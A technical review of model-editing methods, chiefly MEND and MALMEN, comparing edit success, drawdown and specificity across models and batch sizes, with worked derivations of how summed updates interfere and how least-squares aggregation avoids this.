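Mitchell and colleagues tested MEND in 2021 on four of the largest language models then publicly available and on three small ones. All methods edited the same matrices. Plain fine-tuning ran on each edit for at most 100 steps, stopping once the wanted answer became the most probable, with a learning rate chosen separately for different models. Each table cell gives edit success, with drawdown in brackets. Drawdown is measured in perplexity for the Wikitext edits and in accuracy for the others.

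| Model and edits | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with KL penalty | KnowledgeEditor | ENN | MEND |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo 2.7B, Wikitext | 0.55 (0.195) | 0.40 (0.026) | 0.00 (0.137) | not run | 0.81 (0.057) |
| GPT-J 6B, Wikitext | 0.80 (0.125) | 0.36 (0.109) | 0.01 (0.068) | not run | 0.88 (0.031) |
| T5-XL 2.8B, zsRE | 0.58 (< 0.001) | 0.55 (< 0.001) | 0.03 (< 0.001) | not run | 0.88 (0.001) |
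| T5-XXL 11B, zsRE | 0.87 (< 0.001) | 0.85 (< 0.001) | 0.04 (< 0.001) | not run | 0.89 (< 0.001) |
| BERT-base 110M, FEVER | 0.76 (< 0.001) | 0.64 (< 0.001) | 0.95 (0.004) | 0.99 (0.003) | > 0.99 (< 0.001) |
| BART-base 139M, zsRE | 0.96 (< 0.001) | 0.89 (< 0.001) | 0.98 (< 0.001) | 0.99 (< 0.001) | 0.98 (0.002) |
| distilGPT-2 82M, Wikitext | 0.29 (0.938) | 0.17 (0.059) | 0.25 (0.595) | 0.93 (0.094) | 0.86 (0.225) |

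MEND has the highest edit success on all four large models, but its lead over plain fine-tuning varies widely with the model and the task. The lead is 0.30 on T5-XL but only 0.02 on T5-XXL, the largest model, which is too small to rank the two methods when each editor comes from a single training run. The results therefore don't show the lead growing with model size. On GPT-J the lead is also modest, at 0.08, but fine-tuning raised perplexity four times as much as MEND did. On every model, MEND makes an edit in one step, while fine-tuning takes up to 100.

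Mitchell's code measures edit success as accuracy on one rephrasing per edit and leaves out the edited question, so it is somewhat stricter than the published definition. This helps explain why fine-tuning can score just 0.58 on T5-XL even though it normally continues until the model answers the edited question correctly. The code also counts an answer as correct only if every token is right, so a Wikitext edit that produces nine of the ten target tokens counts as a failure.

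The edits may have damaged the T5 models more than their tiny drawdown indicates. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that these models had not finished learning to answer questions, so each edit also gave them a little extra training on the task, which could have offset some of the lost accuracy. They also took their scores from the same validation set they used to decide when to stop training. This may favour the learned editors slightly, though hardly enough to explain a gap like the one on T5-XL.

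Among the small models, ENN had better edit success and drawdown than MEND on Wikitext. ENN, the older method, was at least as good as MEND where memory is not a constraint and the model's owner is willing to retrain it.

The high scores on FEVER and zsRE are also less impressive than they look, because a simple lookup method achieves them too. Mitchell and colleagues stored the average final-layer vector of each edited question with its new answer, and returned that answer whenever a new question's vector was close enough. The lookup scored 0.96 on FEVER and above 0.99 on zsRE, but only 0.001 on Wikitext and 0.32 on a harder version of zsRE, where MEND scored 0.66. It also depends on a well-chosen distance threshold. Doubling the threshold raised drawdown to 0.25 on FEVER and 0.22 on zsRE, and halving it cut edit success to 0.70 on both.

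Mishra and colleagues later obtained almost the same figures for MEND: 0.88 on T5-XL, 0.81 on GPT-Neo, 0.98 on BART and 0.86 on distilGPT-2. In their tests on new tasks, MEND scored 0.99 on MultiNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, but only 0.76 on a dataset where the model assigns one of 32 emotions to a situation. ENN also scored 0.76 on the emotion dataset, and fine-tuning scored 0.53.

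The ablations showed that editing attention matrices instead of feed-forward ones lowers edit success. On GPT-J, it also quadrupled the rise in perplexity, from 0.031 to 0.122. The number of edited layers seems to matter less. Mishra and colleagues trained a MEND editor for only one layer, the one with the highest average loss-gradient magnitude across its weights. This editor matched the full editor's edit success on GPT-Neo, T5-XL and FEVER, with equal or slightly lower drawdown, and on FEVER it needed 45,000 training steps instead of 55,000. MEND's default of editing the last two or three blocks therefore appears to change more of the model than these edits require.

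### Edits that spread too far or not far enough

Mitchell and colleagues also published individual edits meant to correct real errors, including some edits that went wrong. The table shows three edits to T5-large, a question-answering model with 770 million parameters.

| Edit | Question after the edit | Answer before | Answer after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Astra's maker is Opel | What car company makes the Mustang? | Ford | Ford |
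| | What car company makes the F-150? | Ford | Opel |
| | What car company makes the Golf? | Volkswagen | Opel |
| Michael Jackson recorded *Thriller* | What artist recorded *Dark Side of the Moon*? | Pink Floyd | Pink Floyd |
| | What band recorded *Back in Black*? | AC/DC | Michael Jackson |
| Skidmore, Owings & Merrill designed the Burj Khalifa | What firm was behind the design for the Burj Khalifa? | McKim, Mead & White | Skidmore, Owings & Merrill |
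| | What firm did the Burj Khalifa? | Jumeirah Group | Jumeirah Group |

The Opel and Michael Jackson errors are examples of overgeneralisation, in which the model gives the new answer to questions that only resemble the edited one. The last row is an example of undergeneralisation, since the model did not give the new answer when the edited question was reworded, though the rewording is odd enough that a person might hesitate too. The examples are hand-picked, so they show that both failures occur, but not how often.

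After the Astra edit, the model still correctly named the makers of the Tesla Model S, the Jeep Wrangler and the Mustang. The edit may have made Opel more likely for all questions about a car's maker, but changed the answer only where the model had given its original answer a lower probability.

Overgeneralisation follows from how training selects unrelated inputs. Mitchell's code draws them uniformly at random, so an edit about the Astra will typically be paired with a question about a mountain or a soap opera. If one question in a thousand were as close to the edit as the Golf question is to the Astra question, 55,000 training steps would include only about 55 such pairs. Training therefore rarely penalises the editor for extending a new answer to nearby questions it doesn't apply to, while every step includes a rephrasing that rewards the editor for extending the answer to similar wording.

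An edit affects another input u′ in proportion to the dot product ũ · u′. The vectors for the Astra and Golf questions presumably share a large component that represents a question about a car company. To leave the answer about the Golf unchanged, the editor would have to remove this component from ũ and keep the part specific to the Astra, but it fails to learn this. The locality loss provides almost no signal to remove the shared component, since a question about a soap opera has little of it and its answer stays the same either way.

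Drawdown can miss the same errors, because its test inputs are also random. A model can have a drawdown below 0.001 and still attribute the Golf to Opel. Accuracy-based drawdown can miss an error even on a closely related question. When Mitchell and colleagues edited T5-small to name Andrés Manuel López Obrador as president of Mexico, the model also began to name him as vice president. Its earlier answer for vice president was already wrong, so its accuracy did not fall.

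They proposed harder unrelated examples, or a different locality loss, as possible remedies. Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*, then built a harder test from unrelated questions whose sentence embeddings (vectors that represent meaning) are close to the edit's. For an edit about the class of the ship USS Lawrence, for example, one such question is about the class of USS Sumner. They applied ten edits at once to T5-large and defined drawdown as the share of unrelated answers that changed. With MEND, this share was 18.7% for random questions and 25.5% for similar ones. Answers to similar questions therefore changed more often, but many answers to random questions also changed, probably because the ten edits interfered with each other.

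Their general set-up draws training and test examples in the same way. If they trained MEND's editor on the similar questions too, then harder examples alone did not solve the problem. They suspect that the limitation is the gradient. Different parts of a network may handle different inputs, so the gradient for one question may not contain enough information about how the model processes another, and the editor has no other information for judging which inputs an edit should affect.

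## How edit success falls when MEND applies many edits at once

Updating a model often means changing many facts at once. In *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) give the example of the November 2022 US elections, when voters filled 435 House seats, 35 Senate seats and 36 governorships. MEND can apply any number of edits in one weight change, but a smaller share of them succeeds as the number grows.

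To apply a batch of edits, MEND adds up the rank-1 matrices for all tokens of all edit pairs and changes the weights once. The editor network never compares two edits, so it cannot adjust one to keep it from interfering with another.

### Why summed edits interfere

Take k edits with one token each, and let uᵢ and δᵢ be the vectors for edit i at some layer. MEND changes the layer's weights by

W ← W − α Σᵢ δ̃ᵢũᵢᵀ.

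When the edited model receives question j, the layer's output for the input uⱼ changes by

−α Σᵢ δ̃ᵢ(ũᵢ · uⱼ) = −α δ̃ⱼ(ũⱼ · uⱼ) − α Σᵢ≠ⱼ δ̃ᵢ(ũᵢ · uⱼ).

The term with δ̃ⱼ is the change that edit j would make on its own. Each of the other k − 1 edits adds an unwanted term whose size depends on the overlap between its ũᵢ and the input uⱼ. The output for an unrelated question with input u′ changes by −α Σᵢ δ̃ᵢ(ũᵢ · u′), so drawdown can also grow with the number of edits.

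Two edits are enough to show the effect. Let the first have u₁ = (1, 2), ũ₁ = (1.5, 2) and δ̃₁ = (3, 0), as in the earlier example of a trained editor. Alone, it changes the output for u₁ by −α(16.5, 0). Now add a second edit with u₂ = ũ₂ = (2, 1) and δ̃₂ = (−3, 1), which alone would change the output for u₂ by −α(−15, 5). The overlaps are ũ₂ · u₁ = 4 and ũ₁ · u₂ = 5, so the summed update gives

- for u₁: −α[(16.5, 0) + 4(−3, 1)] = −α(4.5, 4)
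- for u₂: −α[(−15, 5) + 5(3, 0)] = −α(0, 5).

The first edit loses almost three quarters of its effect on the first output entry and gains an unwanted change in the second. The second edit loses all of its effect on the first entry. Each edit would have worked as designed if MEND had applied it alone.

How fast the unwanted terms build up depends on their directions. Suppose each is 5% as large as the wanted term. In a batch of 125 edits, the 124 unwanted terms would add up to about 0.56 times the wanted term if their directions were random, and 6.2 times if they all pointed the same way. Real batches probably fall in between, because questions share components such as "this is a question about a person", while their answers differ.

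An editor trained on batches can learn to remove from ũ the component that most questions share, since it causes interference in almost every batch. The editor can't remove an overlap specific to two questions in a batch, because it never receives both at once. Some overlap is also unavoidable with enough edits. GPT-J's first feed-forward matrix takes inputs with 4,096 entries, so at most 4,096 one-token edits could be made there without any overlap.

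Ordinary fine-tuning also sums overlapping gradients from many examples, but Tan and colleagues argue that summing is justified in fine-tuning and not in MEND. The average gradient of a random fine-tuning batch is an unbiased estimate of the average gradient over all the data. Each output of an editor network is meant to carry out a whole edit in one step, not to estimate a quantity common to all the edits, so adding the outputs has no comparable statistical meaning. Fine-tuning also takes many small steps and recomputes δ after each one, so it can correct interference from earlier steps, whereas MEND computes every δ on the unedited model and takes a single step.

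Tan and colleagues measured the interference directly in GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model. For each token, they calculated the difference between the change that the combined update makes to a layer's output and the change that the token's own update would make, then divided this difference by the size of the token's own change. When the updates are summed, the difference is exactly the unwanted terms in the formula above. Its average relative size rose with the number of edits. Least-squares aggregation, their replacement for the sum, reduced it by a factor of about 1,000.

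The formula holds exactly for one matrix and a fixed input. MEND edits several blocks, so changing one block also changes the inputs to the next, an effect the formula omits.

### Up to 125 edits on a small model

Mitchell and colleagues tested batches of up to 125 zsRE edits on BART-base, which has 139 million parameters. For each batch size, they trained a separate editor on batches of that size. They did the same for Editable Neural Networks (ENN), which trains the model itself to be easy to edit. The last two columns of the table come from Tan and colleagues, who repeated the MEND experiment with a weaker penalty for changing other answers.

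| Edits at once | ENN: edit success | MEND: edit success | MEND: drawdown | MEND, weaker penalty: edit success | drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.002 | not run | not run |
| 5 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.005 | 0.99 | 0.007 |
| 25 | 0.35 | 0.89 | 0.011 | 0.98 | 0.015 |
| 75 | 0.16 | 0.78 | 0.011 | 0.89 | 0.026 |
| 125 | 0.11 | 0.67 | 0.012 | 0.91 | 0.040 |

In the original experiment, MEND's edit success fell from 0.98 for a single edit to 0.67 for 125 edits applied at once. Larger batches still produced more successful edits in total, but going from 75 to 125 edits raised the number of successes only from about 58 to about 84.

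ENN was slightly better than MEND for one edit but far worse for 25 or more. A likely reason is that ENN applies the plain gradient, so its update keeps the overlaps between the original vectors u. MEND can change u before it forms the update, and training on batches encourages it to reduce those overlaps.

BART-base is about 80 times smaller than T5-XXL, the largest model in the single-edit tests, so the table is no evidence that MEND can apply batches of edits to models with billions of parameters. The "scale" in the MEND paper's title refers to model size. The task was also easy, because zsRE answers are short and De Cao and colleagues had already trained this BART model on zsRE questions. Mitchell and colleagues did not test batches of Wikitext edits, whose ten-token targets were much harder for other editors even when the edits were applied one at a time.

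The MEND paper gives two results for 25 edits. The text reports 96% edit success with less than a 1% loss of accuracy, but the table shows an edit success of 0.89 and an accuracy loss of 0.011. The table in an earlier version of the paper had 0.96 and 0.008, so the sentence in the text is probably left over from that version. The revised table also lowers the single-edit score from above 0.99 to 0.98, which is consistent with the paper's main results. The figure to use is 0.89, which Tan and colleagues also took as the original result.

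### How much of the fall comes from the training loss

In the original experiment, MEND's edit success fell by 22 points as the number of simultaneous edits rose from 25 to 125, while drawdown hardly rose. The training loss may explain this. It weights the locality loss ten times as heavily as the edit loss, so when a larger batch makes it impossible to keep both low, MEND learns to leave other answers unchanged even if some edits fail.

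The repeat by Tan and colleagues supports this explanation. When they gave the two losses equal weight, edit success for 125 edits rose from 0.67 to 0.91, but drawdown more than tripled, from 0.012 to 0.040. The original 0.67 therefore reflects one trade-off between making the edits and protecting other answers, and a summed update on BART-base can achieve more. Losing four percentage points of accuracy on other questions is a lot for 125 corrections, so the weaker penalty does not solve the problem.

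The comparison is imperfect because the repeat used a new implementation with different training settings, and its edit success includes the edited question itself, which Mitchell's code leaves out. The repeat also scored higher with 125 edits than with 75, so differences of a few points may be noise. A gap of 24 points is much too large for the changes in setup or noise to explain.

### Ten to 75 edits on a larger model

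In 2022, the group that developed MEND tested it with ten edits at once on T5-large and compared it with other methods, including SERAC, a newer editor that stores corrections outside the model's weights. The table gives the results for ordinary zsRE questions. Drawdown is again the share of unrelated answers that changed.

| Method | Edit success | Drawdown |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.57 | 0.054 |
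| ENN | 0.79 | 0.354 |
| MEND | 0.82 | 0.187 |
| Lookup of stored edits | 0.94 | 0.051 |
| SERAC | 0.99 | 0.009 |

MEND's edit success is only somewhat below the 0.88 it reached with single edits on the larger T5-XL. The damage to other answers, measured as drawdown, is more striking. It can't be compared with the 0.012 drawdown for BART-base, because it counts every changed answer, including a change from one wrong answer to another, and T5-large gives many wrong answers to begin with. Even so, the simple lookup method did better than MEND on both edit success and drawdown.

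The researchers then increased the batch to 75 edits, using one MEND editor trained on single edits and another trained on batches of ten. At this batch size, the share of unrelated answers that MEND changed was larger than the share of edits that succeeded. Training on batches of ten did not reliably help. However, neither editor had trained on batches close to 75, while the BART-base editor that scored 0.78 had trained on batches of 75.

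MEND also scored poorly on three harder tasks in the same study. With ten edits and test questions that included true-or-false versions and logical consequences of the edit, its edit success was 0.48. In a fact-checking task based on revisions to Wikipedia, it scored 0.60, close to chance. It did no better than chance at changing a chatbot's sentiment about five topics at once. The study has no single-edit results for these tasks, so it is unclear how much batching contributed to the low scores.

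### Up to 10,000 edits on GPT-J

Meng and colleagues tested much larger batches on the six-billion-parameter model GPT-J to compare MEND with their own method, MEMIT, which calculates weight changes without an editor network. They used CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 false statements for models to learn. For example, one edit changes the American football player Percy Snow from a linebacker to a goaltender. An edit counts as successful if the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the true one, even if a third answer is more probable than both.

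The experiments covered 17 batch sizes, from one edit to 10,000. MEND did well with one edit, but its performance had dropped rapidly by six edits, and it had lost all efficacy before 1,000. The table shows the results, in percent, for 10,000 edits and for a separate test on 10,000 true facts from zsRE. The zsRE test requires the model's most probable answer to be right.

| Method | zsRE: efficacy | generalization | specificity | CounterFact: efficacy | generalization | specificity |
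|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited GPT-J | 26.4 | 25.8 | 27.0 | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 |
| MEND | 19.4 | 18.6 | 22.4 | 15.7 | 18.5 | 83.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 69.6 | 64.8 | 24.1 | 99.4 | 77.0 | 46.9 |
| MEMIT | 96.7 | 89.7 | 26.6 | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 |

On zsRE, the edited model did worse than the unedited one on the questions MEND was meant to correct. On CounterFact, MEND left the model almost unchanged, which explains its high specificity. Fine-tuning did better than MEND on the edits, but on CounterFact it left the model unable to generate normal text.

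Meng and colleagues describe the tiny effect on CounterFact as curious, and interference does not fully explain it. Ten thousand full-size updates should change a model a great deal unless they cancel almost exactly. One possible cause is that the code averaged the loss over the batch, which would make each edit's δ about 10,000 times smaller than for a single edit. The editor normalises its input with fixed statistics from training, so it would then receive vectors unlike any it had trained on. Neither paper tests this explanation, but it means the result for 10,000 edits may not measure interference alone.

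### Did the GPT-J test use the wrong editor?

Tan and colleagues fairly object that the GPT-J test used a MEND editor trained to make one edit at a time. Such training teaches the editor to limit each edit's effect on other inputs, but it doesn't penalise the combined effect of hundreds of edits, which can do damage even if each edit is harmless alone. The decline by six edits is therefore weak evidence about MEND as its developers used it for batches. The developers' BART-base editor, trained on five edits at a time, still scored 0.97.

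To give MEND a fairer test, Tan and colleagues trained it on batches of edits and tuned its settings for them. The original training procedure stores the editor's intermediate results for every token, which soon exceeds a GPU's memory, so they split the computation into smaller parts. They tested this version of MEND on GPT-J with batches of 32 or more edits. Its specificity was similar to that of the other methods, but its efficacy and generalization were much worse. Their own least-squares method could apply more than a hundred times as many edits as MEND with similar performance.

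They also isolated the effect of summing by training two versions of their own editor on batches of 512 edits, one that summed the updates and one that combined them by least squares. On GPT-2 with zsRE edits, summing gave 52.2% efficacy, against 99.7% for least squares. These scores count correct tokens, so 52.2% does not mean that the model got half of the answers fully right. On BERT-base with FEVER edits, the efficacy gap was smaller, at 79.1% against 93.0%, but summing also gave lower specificity, at 72.9% against 89.5%.

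The objection therefore changes the estimate of how many edits it takes for MEND to start declining, but MEND still fails on large batches. With an editor trained to make many edits at once, MEND can apply dozens together to a small model, and perhaps more than a hundred if some loss of accuracy elsewhere is acceptable. For hundreds of edits, training on batches of that size does not prevent the harm caused by adding the updates together.

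## Combining many edits by least squares: MALMEN

Tan and colleagues designed MALMEN (Massive Language Model Editing Network) to avoid the harm caused by adding updates together. It keeps MEND's editor network, which produces a separate update for each token. MALMEN then computes a single weight change that has nearly the same effect on each token as that token's own update would have.

### From a sum to a least-squares problem

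For token j, the editor returns ũⱼ and δ̃ⱼ, and the update for that token alone is Sⱼ = −αδ̃ⱼũⱼᵀ. When the layer receives the input uⱼ, this update changes its output by

dⱼ = Sⱼuⱼ = −α(ũⱼ · uⱼ)δ̃ⱼ.

MALMEN uses dⱼ as the target for that token. It puts the inputs of all n tokens side by side as the columns of a matrix U, and the n targets as the columns of a matrix D. A weight change S alters the outputs for these inputs by SU, so a perfect S would give SU = D. MALMEN finds the S that minimises

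‖SU − D‖² + λ‖S‖²,

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries of a matrix. The first term is the total squared error over all tokens, and the second penalises large weight changes. Setting the derivative with respect to S to zero gives S(UUᵀ + λI) = DUᵀ, where I is the identity matrix, and therefore

S = DUᵀ(UUᵀ + λI)⁻¹.

The factor DUᵀ equals Σⱼ dⱼuⱼᵀ, a sum of rank-1 matrices much like MEND's. The inverse corrects this sum for overlaps between inputs. This is easier to see in the equivalent form S = D(UᵀU + λI)⁻¹Uᵀ, because UᵀU contains the dot product of every pair of inputs, information that MEND's editor does not receive.

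λ is also needed to compute the solution when there are fewer tokens than entries in u, because UUᵀ then has no inverse. When Tan and colleagues removed λ and trained on batches of 512 edits, training on BERT-base stopped with a singular-matrix error, and the editor for GPT-2 scored zero on every measure. MALMEN learns a separate λ for each edited matrix, together with the editor's parameters.

### Two conflicting edits, worked through

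Suppose a layer has two input entries and one output. One edit has the input u₁ = (1, 0) and needs the output to rise by 1. Another has the input u₂ = (0.8, 0.6) and needs the output to fall by 1. The inputs are similar, since both have length 1 and their dot product is 0.8. If the separate updates are (1, 0) and (−0.8, −0.6), each produces exactly the required change when applied alone.

Their sum is (0.2, −0.6), which equals DUᵀ here. With λ = 0.1, UUᵀ + λI has rows (1.74, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.46), and multiplying (0.2, −0.6) by its inverse gives (0.667, −2). With λ = 0, the result is (1, −3). The last column of the table gives the effect on another question, whose input is (0, 1).

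| Method | S | Change for u₁ (wanted: +1) | Change for u₂ (wanted: −1) | Length of S | Change for (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | (0.2, −0.6) | +0.2 | −0.2 | 0.63 | −0.6 |
| Least squares, λ = 0.1 | (0.667, −2) | +0.667 | −0.667 | 2.11 | −2 |
| Least squares, λ = 0 | (1, −3) | +1 | −1 | 3.16 | −3 |

Summing produces only a fifth of each intended change. Exact least squares produces both changes in full, but its weight change is five times as large. It must be this large because the two inputs differ by only (0.2, −0.6), a vector of length 0.63, and S must turn that into an output difference of 2. As a side effect, the other question's output moves by 3, three times as far as either edit required. Setting λ to 0.1 reduces both the edits and this side effect by a third.

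The exact solution grows steeply as conflicting inputs become more alike. For two unit-length inputs with dot product c and opposite targets, it is 1/(1 − c) times as large as the sum of the separate updates, or 5 times for c = 0.8 and 100 times for c = 0.99.

Summing edits that agree causes the opposite problem. If both edits needed +1, the sum would be (1.8, 0.6), which raises both outputs by 1.8 instead of 1. The exact solution, (1, 0.333), is smaller than the sum. Matching the targets exactly therefore requires a larger weight change than the sum only when similar inputs need different outputs.

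### What the solve changes about the editor

In MEND, ũ determines which other inputs an edit affects. MALMEN uses ũ only in the dot product ũ · u, a single number that scales δ̃. The rows of S are combinations of the original inputs u, whatever the editor returns.

For a batch of one token, the formula reduces to S = duᵀ/(u · u + λ). This edit affects every other question in proportion to how much the question's input overlaps with u. If the edit is about the maker of the Astra, the overlap includes the component that all questions about car makers share, and the editor cannot remove it. In a larger batch, other edits can remove it, because S has to separate their inputs to give each its own answer. MALMEN thus loses some control over single edits, which matters less in the large batches it is meant for.

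Tan and colleagues took the idea of treating a layer as a memory that maps inputs to outputs from Meng and colleagues, whose MEMIT also solves a least-squares problem. In the notation used here, MEMIT's weight change is

S = DUᵀ(UUᵀ + C)⁻¹,

where C is a constant times the average of uuᵀ over 100,000 samples of Wikipedia text. MEMIT finds the wanted changes D by gradient descent, with 25 steps for each edit on GPT-J, whereas MALMEN gets them from one pass through its editor.

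MALMEN's λI gives every S of a given size the same penalty. With MEMIT's C, the penalty is proportional to the average squared change in the layer's output on ordinary text, so S can be large in directions that the layer's inputs rarely take on such text. The size of a weight change is a poor guide to its effect on behaviour, so MEMIT's penalty is better suited to limiting side effects. MALMEN has to rely mostly on training for this, where the locality loss favours targets D that do little damage elsewhere.

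MEMIT edits one layer at a time and recomputes the next layer's inputs after each change, whereas MALMEN edits all its layers at once using inputs from the unedited model. The inputs to MALMEN's later layers are therefore slightly out of date. Tan and colleagues argue that ordinary fine-tuning has the same flaw, and that editing more layers usually improves the results of both fine-tuning and MALMEN.

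### Training on thousands of edits with limited memory

MEND's training procedure backpropagates through the edited model and the editor in one pass, which takes too much memory for large batches. Tan and colleagues split the computation so that each network can process its data in small batches:

1. Run the unedited language model on the edit pairs and store u and δ.
2. Pass these vectors through the editor without keeping intermediate results, solve for S and change the weights.
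3. Run the edited model on the rephrasings and unrelated questions, and add up H, the gradient of the training loss with respect to the new weights.
4. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to each target, which is gⱼ = H(UUᵀ + λI)⁻¹uⱼ.
5. Pass u and δ through the editor again, this time keeping intermediate results for one small batch at a time, and backpropagate the quantity gⱼ · dⱼ with gⱼ held constant.

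The split works because H contains all the information the editor needs about the language model's errors, and H is the same size as the weight matrix however many edits there are. Step 4 applies the chain rule to the formula for S, and a similar formula gives the gradient for λ. The split procedure yields the same gradient as the one-pass procedure but runs the editor twice.

On GPT-2, Tan and colleagues found that the split procedure needed only slightly more memory as the batch grew from 32 to 8,192 edits.

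Some storage still grows with the number of edits, because MALMEN must keep u and δ for every token. For the six matrices it edits in GPT-J, these vectors take about half a megabyte per token in 32-bit format, or 4 GB for 8,192 single-token edits. They can be moved out of the processor's memory. The code that Tan, Zhang and Fu (2024) released with the conference version, *Massive Editing for Large Language Models via Meta Learning*, requires an empty folder for cache files, which presumably hold the vectors.

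### Why MALMEN uses only the answer tokens

MEND uses every token of an edit pair for which u and δ are nonzero, whereas MALMEN uses only the positions where the model outputs the answer. In GPT-J, these are the last token of the question and every answer token except the last. In BERT-base, which assigns a label to a whole claim, the only such position is the special token at the start of the text.

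With 8,192 edits on GPT-J, using only the answer tokens instead of all tokens cut the run time from 7.2 hours to 4.4 hours. It also raised efficacy from 94.0% to 99.7% and generalization from 85.5% to 92.8%, while specificity fell slightly, from 25.9% to 25.1%.

A likely reason for the improvement is that every token adds a column to U and D, and one matrix S has to fit them all. Tokens in the middle of a question use up part of S's capacity, though their outputs affect the answer only indirectly. Small batches leave capacity to spare, and the extra tokens can help. With 512 edits on BERT-base, using all tokens raised efficacy from 93.0% to 97.0%.

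### Results for up to 16,384 edits

Tan and colleagues edited the second feed-forward matrix in the last six blocks of BERT-base, GPT-2 and GPT-J, and in the last three blocks of both the encoder and decoder of T5-XL. They compared variants of the method by making 512 edits at a time. The table shows efficacy, generalization and specificity as percentages.

| Version | BERT-base, FEVER | GPT-2, zsRE |
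|---|---|---|
| MALMEN | 93.0 / 85.8 / 89.5 | 99.7 / 96.1 / 16.5 |
| Updates summed | 79.1 / 75.1 / 72.9 | 52.2 / 50.7 / 17.0 |
| First feed-forward matrix edited | 50.3 / 50.3 / 51.0 | 97.7 / 89.1 / 15.8 |
| All tokens used | 97.0 / 90.0 / 90.3 | 99.2 / 94.0 / 16.6 |

The first two versions use the same editor network design, so MALMEN's higher efficacy comes from how it combines the updates. On GPT-2, it achieves this with almost no loss of specificity. The choice of which matrix to edit also matters, at least on BERT-base, where editing the first feed-forward matrix left every score near 50%, the level expected from guessing.

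The largest batches, tested on T5-XL and GPT-J, contained 16,384 edits. On GPT-J, MALMEN made edits more successfully than MEMIT and took roughly a third of the time. Its specificity in these tests was always within two percentage points of the best method's.

A batch of 16,384 also reaches a mathematical limit. The second feed-forward matrix in GPT-J takes inputs with 16,384 entries, so at most 16,384 tokens can have linearly independent inputs. With more tokens, no S can in general match every target exactly, so least squares leaves some error even with λ = 0.

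These scores are not comparable with those in the MEND paper. Mitchell and colleagues used many false answers as targets and gave no credit for partly correct ones, whereas Tan and colleagues taught GPT-2, T5-XL and GPT-J the correct answers and counted correct tokens. A model already knows some correct answers before any edit, and true answers may also be easier to teach because they fit with what else the model learned in training.

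The BERT-base edits left less room for error because each one reversed a label the model had just been trained to give. Ordinary fine-tuning could therefore lower its loss by reversing all the model's labels, so a slightly wrong learning rate made it fail on either the edits or the unrelated claims. The gap between efficacy and generalization was also larger for fine-tuning than for MEND or MALMEN, which train on rephrasings.

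### Why specificity is only about 25%

Tan and colleagues measure specificity as accuracy against the reference answers to unrelated questions from Natural Questions. GPT-J gets most such questions wrong before any edit, scoring 27.0% in the similar test by Meng and colleagues. Its specificity of 25.1% after editing therefore suggests that the edits probably lowered accuracy by only about two points. GPT-2's 16.5% is also low because the unedited model answers few such questions correctly, being much smaller and not trained in question answering.

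The low starting point also makes the measure insensitive. Wan, Lao and colleagues (2025) object in *Massive Editing for Large Language Models Based on Dynamic Weight Generation* that accuracy below 30% doesn't show whether the model's wrong answers have changed, so they count unchanged answers instead. The BERT-base result is more informative because that model had been trained on the task before editing.

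### Tests by other groups

Several groups have re-run MALMEN, mostly on newer models, and the two compared below got mixed results. In *EMSEdit*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2025) applied 16,384 zsRE edits or 8,192 CounterFact edits at once. In *Hierarchical Orthogonal Residual Spread for Precise Massive Editing in Large Language Models*, Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied 8,000 of either kind. The table shows MALMEN's scores in percent, with the original GPT-J result in the first row.

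| Test | Model | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zsRE, 8,192 edits (Tan and colleagues) | GPT-J | 99.7 | 92.8 | 25.1 |
| zsRE, 8,000 edits (Gu and colleagues) | GPT-J | 98.8 | 88.5 | 24.5 |
| | Llama 2 7B | 90.1 | 82.9 | 45.8 |
| | Mistral 7B | 93.0 | 85.3 | 45.9 |
| zsRE, 16,384 edits (Li and colleagues) | GPT-J | 46.1 | 44.1 | 27.3 |
| | Llama 3 8B | 69.3 | 66.6 | 45.5 |
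| | Gemma 2 9B | 78.8 | 71.9 | 42.2 |
| CounterFact, 8,000 edits (Gu and colleagues) | GPT-J | 62.4 | 22.3 | 39.1 |
| | Llama 2 7B | 46.0 | 26.2 | 38.0 |
| | Mistral 7B | 94.9 | 50.5 | 63.6 |
| CounterFact, 8,192 edits (Li and colleagues) | GPT-J | 66.9 | 29.6 | 75.9 |
| | Llama 3 8B | 51.1 | 29.6 | 78.4 |
| | Gemma 2 9B | 94.6 | 58.9 | 62.5 |

Gu and colleagues came close to the original GPT-J result with 8,000 zsRE edits, and MALMEN also worked well on Llama 2 and Mistral. Li and colleagues found an efficacy of only 46.1% on GPT-J with 16,384 edits, although Tan and colleagues had reported good results for the same model and number of edits.

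The amount of training may explain much of the difference. Each training step uses a whole batch of edits, so larger batches leave fewer steps. With batches of 4,096, Li and colleagues used up their zsRE training data after 39 steps. The same data would fill only nine batches of 16,384. They also found that MALMEN's scores kept rising with more steps until they had used all the data.

The shortage is worse for CounterFact, which contains 21,919 facts. Setting aside 8,192 for testing would leave too few to fill two batches of that size. But lack of data can't be the whole explanation, because Mistral and Gemma 2 learned about 95% of their CounterFact edits. Even these two models generalized poorly on CounterFact, scoring 50.5% and 58.9%.

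The two groups' CounterFact scores are probably not comparable. Gu and colleagues measured 36.5% generalization for MEMIT on GPT-J, while Meng and colleagues had reported 88.6% with 10,000 edits, so Gu and colleagues seem to use a stricter score. In the test by Gu and colleagues, MALMEN made fewer of the edits successfully than MEMIT but did less damage to other answers, with a specificity of 39.1% against MEMIT's 11.6%.

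Both groups also proposed improvements. Li and colleagues edit each batch in several steps, recomputing the gradient after each step, much as fine-tuning does. With 8,192 zsRE edits on Llama 3, their method's efficacy was 70.2% with one step, 85.9% with two and 94.6% with four. Four steps took four times as much training time per edit as one.

Gu and colleagues keep the least-squares formula but change the targets D and how the editor learns to produce them. They subtract from each layer's targets the part that points in the same direction as the previous layer's, so that neighbouring layers do not repeat the same change. On Llama 2, their method raised efficacy on CounterFact from 46.0% to 83.5% and specificity from 38.0% to 72.7%. This suggests that MALMEN's weak results there come from its targets or its training rather than the least-squares step. The subtraction may matter little, since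 removing it lowered efficacy on zsRE by only 1.5 points.

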